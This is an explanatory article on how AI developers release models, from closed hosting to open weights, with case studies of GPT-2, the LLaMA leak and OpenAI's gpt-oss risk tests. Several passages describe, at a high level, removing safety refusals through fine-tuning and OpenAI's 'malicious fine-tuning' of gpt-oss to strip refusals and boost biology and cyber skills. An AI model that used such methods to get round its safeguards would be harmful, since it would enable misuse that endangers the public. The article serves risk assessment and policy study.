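# Controlled release of AI models: public scrutiny and the risk of misuse

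## What it means to release a model, and why release is disputed

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. Language models produce text and computer code, and image models produce pictures from written descriptions. After training a model, a developer must decide who may use it, who may examine it and whether outsiders may download a copy. These decisions make up the model's release. Researchers and companies have argued about them since at least 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2. Wide release lets outsiders find faults and check the developer's claims, but it also gives the model to people who would use it for fraud, cyberattacks or making child sexual abuse material (called AI CSAM when generative AI produces all or part of it).

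### Weights, copies and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, and anyone who has a copy of them can run and alter the model without its developer. Running a copy costs far less than training the original. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the largest version of Meta's language model Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while the hardware to run it rented for about $4 an hour.

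Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's computers, and people use the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. Under an open-weight release, anyone may download the weights. Companies often call this "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many such releases leave out the training data or the full code needed to rebuild the model from scratch.

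Safeguards, the measures that limit misuse, differ in how well they last once a model can be downloaded. Account monitoring and the classifiers that block dangerous requests run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy can run without them. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, but fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small dataset, can often remove them. A hospital might use the same technique to teach a model medical vocabulary. Filtering the training data lasts longest, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. A user can still give the model the missing information.

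### From fully closed to fully open

A developer can keep a model secret, offer it for public download, or choose one of several arrangements in between. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts these arrangements into six levels.

| Level | Who can use the model | Who can examine it | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Staff, sometimes only some of them | Staff | All use | Everything |
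| Gradual or staged | A group that grows, or a model that grows, with each step | Often chosen partners first, then more people | Use of hosted versions only | Hosted versions and steps still to come |
| Hosted | The public or approved users, through an app | Users, by trying inputs and reading outputs | Requests and accounts | One user's access or the whole service |
| API | Software developers and their customers | Users, with systematic tests and sometimes fine-tuning | Requests, accounts and fine-tuning data | One user's access or the whole service |
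| Downloadable | Anyone with the hardware, or approved recipients | Anyone with a copy, down to the weights | Nothing by default | Future official downloads, but no existing copy |
| Fully open | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone, including the training data and code | Nothing by default | Future official downloads, but no existing copy |

Unlike the other rows, staged release describes a sequence, in which the developer starts with smaller models or fewer users and reviews what happened before going further. GPT-2 came out this way, in four sizes over nine months. Separately, developers choose whether to gate access. They can open a hosted model to everyone or restrict it to approved people and organisations, which is vetted access (companies often say "trusted access"). They can also gate a download, though much less securely, because recipients can pass the file on. Stability AI planned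 to offer its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked after twelve days.

Withdrawal works far better for hosted models. Meta put a public demonstration of its language model Galactica online and took it down within three days, after critics warned that it could generate disinformation. The monitoring column needs a qualification, because many people run open weights on specialised hosting services. These companies know which models they are running, and a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*). The developer still cannot monitor use on a private machine.

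Outsiders can learn a fair amount from a hosted model. EleutherAI, a research collective, used test results from OpenAI's API to work out the undisclosed sizes of the GPT-3 models. For much else, outsiders depend on the system card, the developer's own report on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) provides the theory behind the middle of this range. A model is both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which people can use. Publishing the weights gives away both. A developer that keeps the weights and answers requests through an interface it controls lets people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

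Controlled release needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medicine from the training data or refuse customers who plan to diagnose patients. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to get around those rules. For instance, the developer could keep the weights private and limit the number of requests so that users can't train an imitation on the model's answers.

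A developer could try to publish most of a model and hold back the dangerous part. Researchers at Microsoft tried something like this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate any text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the full chatbot. Shevlane concludes that for this kind of practical knowledge there is no "sweet spot" at which a person knows enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones.

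Structured access can still allow outside scrutiny. A researcher could send the developer a tool for analysing the model's internal workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. Trusted researchers could also get deeper access than ordinary users. In both arrangements, the developer or another gatekeeper decides who can examine the model, and defenders of open release object to that control.

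### The argument for public scrutiny

Public scrutiny means examination by people whom the developer neither chose nor controls, and who are free to publish what they find. The clearest reason to want it is replication. Companies regularly retire hosted models, as Kapoor and colleagues note, and nobody can then repeat the experiments that used them. A researcher who has a model's weights can rerun an experiment years later. Safeguards on hosted models can also block legitimate work. One group needed a model without filters to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic speech.

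Release can also expose faults that a developer misses or would rather not publicise. A company's staff brings a limited range of experience to testing, and Kapoor and colleagues argue from the history of digital technology that wider scrutiny, particularly by the people harmed, finds problems the developers overlooked. Solaiman adds that, because of conflicts of interest, critics inside a company may be unable to publish their findings and may lose their jobs. Outsiders who have the weights can compare a developer's claims with what the model does.

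Open weights also help people who work on defences. Some research into how models reach their outputs requires direct access to the weights. Tse and colleagues argue that red teaming, which means trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find and fix weaknesses, is more realistic when the testers have what an attacker would have. Security teams can also run an open model on their own machines when responding to a break-in, without depending on a remote supplier.

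The broadest argument for open weights is about power. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will and will not do for its users. Open weights let others set different limits, and let smaller firms build products without a large company's permission. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a statement by Thinking Machines Lab, which releases open-weight models, describes safe ones as "public goods".

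Shevlane doubts that giving a technology away distributes power over it. Recipients can use the model as they like, but they have no say in how others use it, and common rules become harder to make. The weak also do not always gain most from wider availability. When handcuffs become easy to buy, for example, the police benefit because they have the authority to use them. According to a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an openly licensed system can stay out of most people's reach because the data, computing power and expertise are elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues themselves concede that weights reveal neither the training data nor how people use the model, and that being able to examine a model does not guarantee that anyone will.

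### The argument for limits

Those who favour limits first point out that a release of weights has, as Seger and colleagues put it, "no 'undo' function". A developer that discovers a dangerous fault can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Users of ordinary software have good reason to install a security update because it protects them. But a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants to use that ability for harm keeps the old copy.

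Safeguards on that copy are weak. Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo safety training, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken it by accident while adapting a model to their needs. Researchers are working on safeguards that resist such changes. The results are promising, but so far these safeguards have been hard to make robust.

Even a few malicious users may be able to cause serious harm. Seger and colleagues observe that an attacker may need only a few answers from a model if one of them exposes a critical flaw in essential infrastructure. Lack of skill also does little to prevent misuse, because one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for people with no training to download. Much of the evidence for this comes from open image models and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

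Advocates of openness reply that publication helps defenders more than attackers, as it usually does with ordinary software, where a programmer can often fix a flaw completely and send out the repair automatically. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that publication will help attackers more than defenders as models grow more capable, because faults inside a model are hard to locate, fixes are partial, and nobody can ensure that users install them. Hosted models carry risk too, since some companies let customers fine-tune them, which can also remove refusals.

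### Marginal risk, step by step

A list of harmful things that someone could do with an open model does not settle whether to release it, because people may already be able to do them by other means. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor and colleagues adapted a method from computer security to assess it. One of their worked examples concerns sexual images of real people, altered without their consent:

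1. Identify the threat: the misuse, the likely offenders and their resources. Here these are mostly individuals and online groups who target acquaintances and public figures.
2. Establish the existing risk. Photo-editing software had long served this purpose, and by 2020 one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques.
3. Establish the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove such images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals between them.
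4. Look for evidence of added risk. Open image models made the images much easier for non-experts to produce, whereas the developer of a closed model can enforce limits. Several real incidents had already harmed people.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is hardly feasible. Action against versions built for abuse, and against the images themselves, is more practical.
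6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already out.

The authors judged the marginal risk in this case to be considerable. They judged it to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cybersecurity. They added that an incomplete analysis could still be correct, but did not by itself show that open models increased the risk.

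The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024 and rested on an explicit assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption looks much weaker now. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI could build complete cyberattacks by itself, five months after Anthropic had announced the first model able to build sophisticated ones. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, and they acknowledge that the same abilities can help defenders.

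Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot weigh added risk against added benefit or deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that small increases in risk can compound into a large one over successive releases. Each open model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little risk.

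### Limits for the most capable models

Seger and colleagues published before this framework appeared, but their argument addresses the complaint about thin evidence. They accepted that open release had done more good than harm for most software and AI, and that the models of 2023 arguably could not yet enable the most extreme harms. They worried about the next generation, some of which would be "too risky to open-source, at least initially". If a release is irreversible, proof of harm that emerges afterwards comes too late to inform the decision. They therefore wanted developers to assess, before release, what a model could do after someone had fine-tuned it for misuse.

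They also argued that other arrangements could provide much of the benefit of openness. A developer can release a model in stages and study its use at each one. It can also give outside organisations access to evaluate the model and report on it, and pay members of the public who report faults. Each of these options has drawbacks. A staged release gives competitors time to win customers, a copy lent to an evaluator can leak, and in 2023 there were few standards for judging an evaluator's skill.

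Seger and colleagues disagree with Kapoor and colleagues less than the slogans "open" and "closed" suggest, since both groups want risk assessed model by model. But where evidence is missing, Kapoor and colleagues see a need for better research, while Seger and colleagues see a reason to hold back the most capable models for a time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the extra risk from open-weight models, compared with closed ones, as unclear.

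### Tiered release

Recent proposals would vary the degree of openness from model to model. Özcan and colleagues, at a Brussels research centre, would leave most systems open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, they suggest letting only credentialed researchers download it, as with databases of sensitive medical and genetic records. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a closed environment where they can experiment with the model without access to its weights. They acknowledge that no open tier may be safe for some future models, which would leave most of the world without them. Their plan depends on common standards, but they found none, so one company could withhold a model as dangerous while another published a comparable one after minimal testing.

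Under the framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026, a developer may release a green-zone model with open weights if the risk stays acceptable even for maliciously altered versions. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, and may host the model while evaluating the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends release. An open model reaches the danger threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because the developer must account for the most that a well-resourced group could extract from the weights. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, only measures elsewhere in society can still reduce the risk.

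Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI helped to write this framework, which cites Z.AI's model GLM-5.3 as an example of staging. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Vetted security partners tested it before the weights went online on 28 August. A month later, Fasano and colleagues judged that the model had no meaningful safeguards against misuse. Their judgment comes from a rival, but it points to a real weakness in the framework, which prescribes a review before release but leaves the final weighing of risk and benefit to the developer.

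## GPT-2 in 2019: a language model released in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, so the model could continue a user's opening sentence for several paragraphs. The results were poor by today's standards. The text repeated itself, changed subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) estimated that about half the attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonably good, with a lower share on technical ones. But good samples stayed coherent for a page or more, and OpenAI decided not to publish the full model.

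### Four releases in nine months

GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. In February OpenAI released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It kept back the three larger versions, the training code and the training data, citing the risk that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure it was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but expected the decision to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

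In its February announcement, OpenAI set no schedule for releasing the larger versions and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it released the 355 million parameter version. OpenAI judged this version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and believed that many groups could already train something similar. It also published hundreds of thousands of sample texts from all four versions, so that people without the larger ones could work on detecting their output.

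The 774 million parameter version followed in August. By then, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company's account of the process, listed useful applications such as grammar correction and code completion, and reported minimal evidence of misuse. OpenAI planned to publish the last version within a few months but said that a partner's findings or misuse of the August version could change this, though it could now stop only that last release.

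OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Other developers had published larger language models since August, so withholding it did little to prevent misuse. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that other developers would have a complete example of a staged release. It also cited the lack of strong evidence of misuse and a survey in which readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's.

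### Four partners and a contract

Before publishing the larger versions, OpenAI shared them with four research organisations. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text the model generated. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text from fine-tuned versions.

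Partners could use the model only for purposes named in their contract, and could not pass it on or use it commercially. They had to send OpenAI a progress update every four weeks and a written report at the end. They also had to send it any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and needed written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. But OpenAI decided what counted as unsafe and had chosen the partners, so this was not public scrutiny. Outsiders could freely examine the smaller versions and the sample texts, but not the full model.

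The arrangement was also hard to expand. Every additional partner made a leak or theft more likely. Solaiman and colleagues describe long negotiations over each agreement and conclude that no standard contract would suit everyone. They suggest vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, as some genetic databases do.

### Whether readers believed the text

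Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain first tested articles that a person had picked from the model's output, as a propagandist might. In one group, 72% of readers judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Picking the best samples hides how bad the others are, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study without human selection.

For each of the three larger versions, OpenAI generated 300 stories that continued the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text. The researchers recruited 200 people per version through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers added up the three ratings and rescaled the total to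 a score from 1 to 10.

The average scores were 6.07 for the 355 million parameter version, 6.72 for the 774 million version and 6.91 for the full model. Only the first increase was statistically significant. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away. One objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Nobody said they thought a machine had written the text.

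OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to publish, although the evidence was weak. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become statistically significant with more respondents. The full model's best stories also did better than its average suggests, which would help someone who selects the best output by hand. Of the 200 readers, 19 gave the full model top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the next version down in size. All the stories also began from the same sentence about one event.

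The comparison also depended on the order of release. OpenAI was in effect estimating the marginal risk of the full model over the 774 million parameter version, which people could already download by November. Moving straight from the 355 million version to the full model would have raised the score by 0.84 points. With two steps, the increases were 0.65 and 0.19, so the final release looked almost harmless.

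### Extremist propaganda

The Middlebury researchers asked whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They collected white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings, fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each collection, and generated about 50 passages from each copy. They had no reliable way to score ideology directly, so they compared the passages' vocabulary with that of the sources and used software to sort them by topic.

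The passages fell into fairly clear groups by ideology and used the characteristic terms of their sources. Some passages contained mistakes. For example, the copy trained on white supremacist texts once produced an argument against Christianity, apparently because one of those texts had set out that view to rebut it. Still, the researchers concluded that a group could use its own texts to produce a large and varied supply of similar material.

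OpenAI published this finding with the full model, so the contract's approval clause did not keep an unwelcome result from the public. The study showed that the adaptation was possible but did not measure how much the model would help an extremist group, which could already write or copy propaganda by hand. The researchers had also not yet tested the passages on readers.

### Why 95% detection was too low

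OpenAI also built a detector for GPT-2's text by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. In a test on 5,000 texts from web pages and 5,000 from the full GPT-2 model, the detector classified about 95% correctly. OpenAI considered this too low for the detector to work alone. In August, it had estimated that a system in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

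The gap between 95% and 99.9% matters because people wrote most of the text online. Suppose a website checks a million posts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are synthetic. A detector that catches 95% of these raises 9,500 correct alarms. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 human posts, it raises 49,500 false alarms, and only about 16% of all its alarms are right. In OpenAI's test, where half the texts were synthetic, 95% of the same detector's alarms would have been right.

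| Synthetic posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the lower rate of false alarms. A detector that still caught 95% of synthetic posts but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human ones would also be right about 91% of the time when it flagged a post. For the same reason, a detector that misses most synthetic text can be useful if it almost never flags human text. The Middlebury researchers found this pattern in a small sample when they tested the detector from GROVER, a model that academic researchers had built to generate and recognise fake news. It missed most of the extremist passages generated by fine-tuned GPT-2 but labelled nearly all human text correctly.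 The researchers argued that experts would have reason to investigate a network if the detector flagged even one or two percent of its posts.

Detection would also be harder outside a laboratory. OpenAI's detector fell below 90% accuracy on texts shorter than about 70 words, which would include many social media posts. In an earlier test, accuracy dropped to 76% after OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews. OpenAI published its detector to help other researchers, but acknowledged that people could use it to check whether their synthetic text would escape notice. Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to rely heavily on other signals, such as how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an IP address.

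### The argument over withholding

Most of the public argument took place before any of this evidence existed. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, Hugh Zhang (2019) distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. He argued that society can protect itself from nuclear weapons only by restricting access to them, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could have his enemies removed from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Decades of Photoshop have made the public more suspicious of images, and Zhang expected people to become suspicious of synthetic text in the same way. He also argued that publishing the model would let other researchers check OpenAI's claims and build on its work.

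Zhang also thought that GPT-2 was too incoherent to be dangerous. He pointed to OpenAI's own showpiece, a story about unicorns that had one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. A later correction weakened this argument. Zhang had linked to the wrong set of unselected samples, and according to the correction, the right ones were much closer in quality to those OpenAI had chosen to display.

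Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, published a reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (Zelikman, 2019). His main worry was astroturfing, or faking public support for a cause. A model doesn't need to stay coherent for a page to write a short comment under a news article. Investigators had spotted an earlier flood of fake comments about US internet rules because the wording hardly varied, and a language model could easily vary it.

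Zelikman also doubted that public awareness would work as well as it had for photographs. People mostly use pictures to support what someone has told them in words. If they had to suspect the words too, websites might have to verify every user's identity, or people might trust only those they already knew. He granted that researchers had legitimate uses for the model and suggested giving it to non-profit institutions under contract.

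The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, objected to how OpenAI had withheld the model, but took no position on whether it should have done so. A few journalists had used the full model before the announcement, while academics could not, and the press ran headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". OpenAI had published a list of dangers without properly analysing any of them, and outsiders could not do the analysis themselves. EFF wanted OpenAI to give at least academic researchers full access.

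EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of its decision as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, this means that a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it secret while the manufacturer fixes it, and then publishes. With GPT-2, the concern was that people would believe fake text, which no manufacturer could fix, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) drew a more favourable comparison with security. Jeremy Howard co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai and had helped develop some of the methods behind models like GPT-2. A zero-day attack uses a flaw before anyone has had time to prepare, and Howard did not want threats of this kind to become normal in AI. He estimated that another organisation would need at least a couple of months and perhaps $100,000 to reproduce GPT-2, which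 left some time to prepare.

But Howard also saw that the $100,000 price would keep out the wrong people. He was most afraid of a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, and a government could easily find the money, while small organisations that wanted to understand or resist such a campaign often could not. He concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

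Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less than their titles suggest. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a date. Zelikman would have preferred a fixed delay to an open-ended one if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would use the time. The harder questions were when the restriction would end and who could study the model in the meantime, and OpenAI had answered neither in February. In its May announcement, OpenAI moved towards the critics on both questions, though its four chosen partners were far fewer than the academics EFF had in mind.

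### How long the restriction lasted

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own 1.5 billion parameter model in about a week, on hardware somewhat more powerful than OpenAI's. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he promised to release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind after talking with other researchers.

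Leahy's model then turned out to be much weaker than he had thought. His *Addendum* (2019) reports results that OpenAI helped him check. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and Leahy's model scored 109.5. He doubted that it could write as well as even the smallest version of GPT-2. He still kept it private, partly because he thought its faults would be easy to fix and someone could use it as a shortcut to a better model.

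In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated GPT-2, which Leahy had failed to do. Neither had worked on language models before. They adapted GROVER's published code and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had recommended, as OpenAI had done. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. Their model performed similarly to GPT-2 on most tests, and they put the weights online. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that many others could do the same, and that OpenAI's delay therefore offered little security.

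They also argued that publishing the model would help defenders, since large language models were the best tools for recognising text from similar models. OpenAI's own results partly contradicted this. Its RoBERTa detector outperformed GPT-2-based detectors of the same size, and a researcher could train such a detector without the withheld weights, using the sample texts OpenAI had published in May. But those samples came from unaltered models, so to prepare for text from fine-tuned ones, defenders needed weights they could fine-tune themselves.

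Anyone who wanted a public model of GPT-2's full size therefore had to wait about six months after OpenAI's announcement. Groups able to train their own waited less, and several trained one without publishing it. Hugging Face, an AI company, held back some of its models, and GROVER's developers released theirs in stages. This cooperation could last only while every capable group agreed. Once the Brown students had published their model, Leahy's decision to keep his private made no difference to what people could download.

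Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, suspects that withholding GPT-2 encouraged the replications, because fewer people would have wanted to prove the company wrong if it had simply published the model. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, also estimated that training the model cost no more than $100,000 in 2019 and $250 to $500 five years later, and concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets so much cheaper so quickly. The students' substitute for OpenAI's unpublished training data was still being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

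### What "no strong evidence of misuse" meant

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had monitored websites and anonymous forums where people organised disinformation and harassment. They found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but nobody sharing working code or documentation for doing so. Most people discussing misuse seemed to have little technical skill, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed much of this discussion to press coverage of the February announcement.

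This method could find amateurs who discussed their plans in public but, as OpenAI acknowledged, not a government or criminal group that worked in private. It was also poorly suited to finding people who simply downloaded a model and used it, because private use left no record at OpenAI. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, the successor that it offered through an API from June 2020, suggests how much it might have missed with GPT-2. The company detected and stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3, some to advertise dubious medical products and others to act out racist fantasies. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says that neither had featured prominently in its early risk assessments, which had concentrated on political disinformation.

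Even if there had been no misuse, that would not show that the caution had worked, because GPT-2 might have been too weak to interest criminals. Telling these explanations apart would require evidence from after the full model's release, but OpenAI made its statement on the day of release. The students' copy had been public since August, which slightly supports the view that the danger was small, but that was only a few months, and few people outside the field would have known how to use it.

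Later events support that view more strongly. Clark wrote in 2024 that all the misuses OpenAI had predicted did occur, but mostly much later and with much better models. Misuse also required simpler tools, and it grew once ordinary people could use a model through a website. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) described five secret campaigns that used its newer models to manipulate public opinion, none of which appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also documents romance and investment scams in which criminals used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages.

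OpenAI's predictions were therefore sound, but GPT-2 was probably too weak to fulfil most of them. The delay did give researchers time to run the partner studies and build detectors, though sharing the model with more academics in February would have produced such work sooner. The delay was also meant as practice in handling high-stakes research. Clark told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that the field would need examples of how to do this, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, told the same magazine that staging had achieved little for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Solaiman found in 2023 that some researchers still recommended staged release. Clark later thought the company should have run more experiments before issuing its warnings. It had tested whether synthetic news could fool readers, for example, but had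 no experiment to support its claim about impersonation, and this made the warnings harder to trust.

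## LLaMA and gpt-oss: language models whose weights left the developer

In February 2023 Meta tried a compromise between hosting a language model and publishing it. Researchers could apply to download the weights of LLaMA, whose largest version had 65 billion parameters, and Meta decided whom to approve. Meta said that large language models still needed research on bias, toxic comments and invented facts. Within days of the announcement, the full model was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could download it. It also appeared on the forum 4chan, according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*.

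### The senators' letter to Meta

In June, Blumenthal and Hawley (2023), who led a US Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread and appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the consequences. They also objected that LLaMA refused so few requests. When asked to write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money, LLaMA complied, while ChatGPT declined.

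The senators had little evidence of serious harm from LLaMA. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford researchers had built a chatbot called Alpaca from it, but soon took it offline after it gave false and troubling answers. The senators found it "easy to imagine" spammers and criminals adopting LLaMA, but their examples of malware, phishing and fraud came from ChatGPT, a hosted model. They argued that a company can update and control a hosted model when abuse appears.

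The senators who wrote to Meta about the LLaMA leak accepted much of the case for openness, but VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science.

### Why vetting works differently for weights

Blumenthal and Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, and whether it had considered giving them access through an API or a sandbox instead of sending them the weights. The company could use the same application form either way, but if it hosts the model, it can close the account of an approved user who turns out to be a fraudster. If an approved recipient leaks the weights, anyone can get the model, including applicants the company rejected.

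The risk therefore grows with the number of recipients, even if nearly all are trustworthy. Suppose each of 1,000 researchers has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file, either deliberately or through theft. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. Cutting the list to 100 people lowers the chance to about 10%, but shuts out most of the researchers the arrangement was meant to help.

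One answer is to host a model first and study its use before deciding whether to publish its weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025), a voluntary guide for developers, lists structured access or staged release among the high-priority measures for reducing risk. The developer could also offer hosted fine-tuning at this stage. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the developer would then have reason to leave the fine-tuning data unrestricted, to see what people would do with the weights.

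Researchers are also looking for ways to hand over only part of a model, for example by running some of it on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. But the constant exchange of data between the two slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts, at least in small models. A developer could also give out an encrypted model that accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing tools can do this for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than LLaMA's 65 billion.

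### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025, six years after GPT-2, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI did not vet recipients, so it had to judge beforehand what the most dangerous of them could do with the models. Developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. But in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out that an attacker can alter the model first. They therefore fine-tuned the larger model to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

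The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. After a short round of this training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

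The researchers then trained the model to improve its skills in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it answered specialist questions using a web browser. For cybersecurity, it attempted 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the release decision:

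1. Could attackers fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability, a danger level in OpenAI's safety policy? In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.
2. Would the release significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology?

For the first question, Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged below High. For the second, they used three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

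| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
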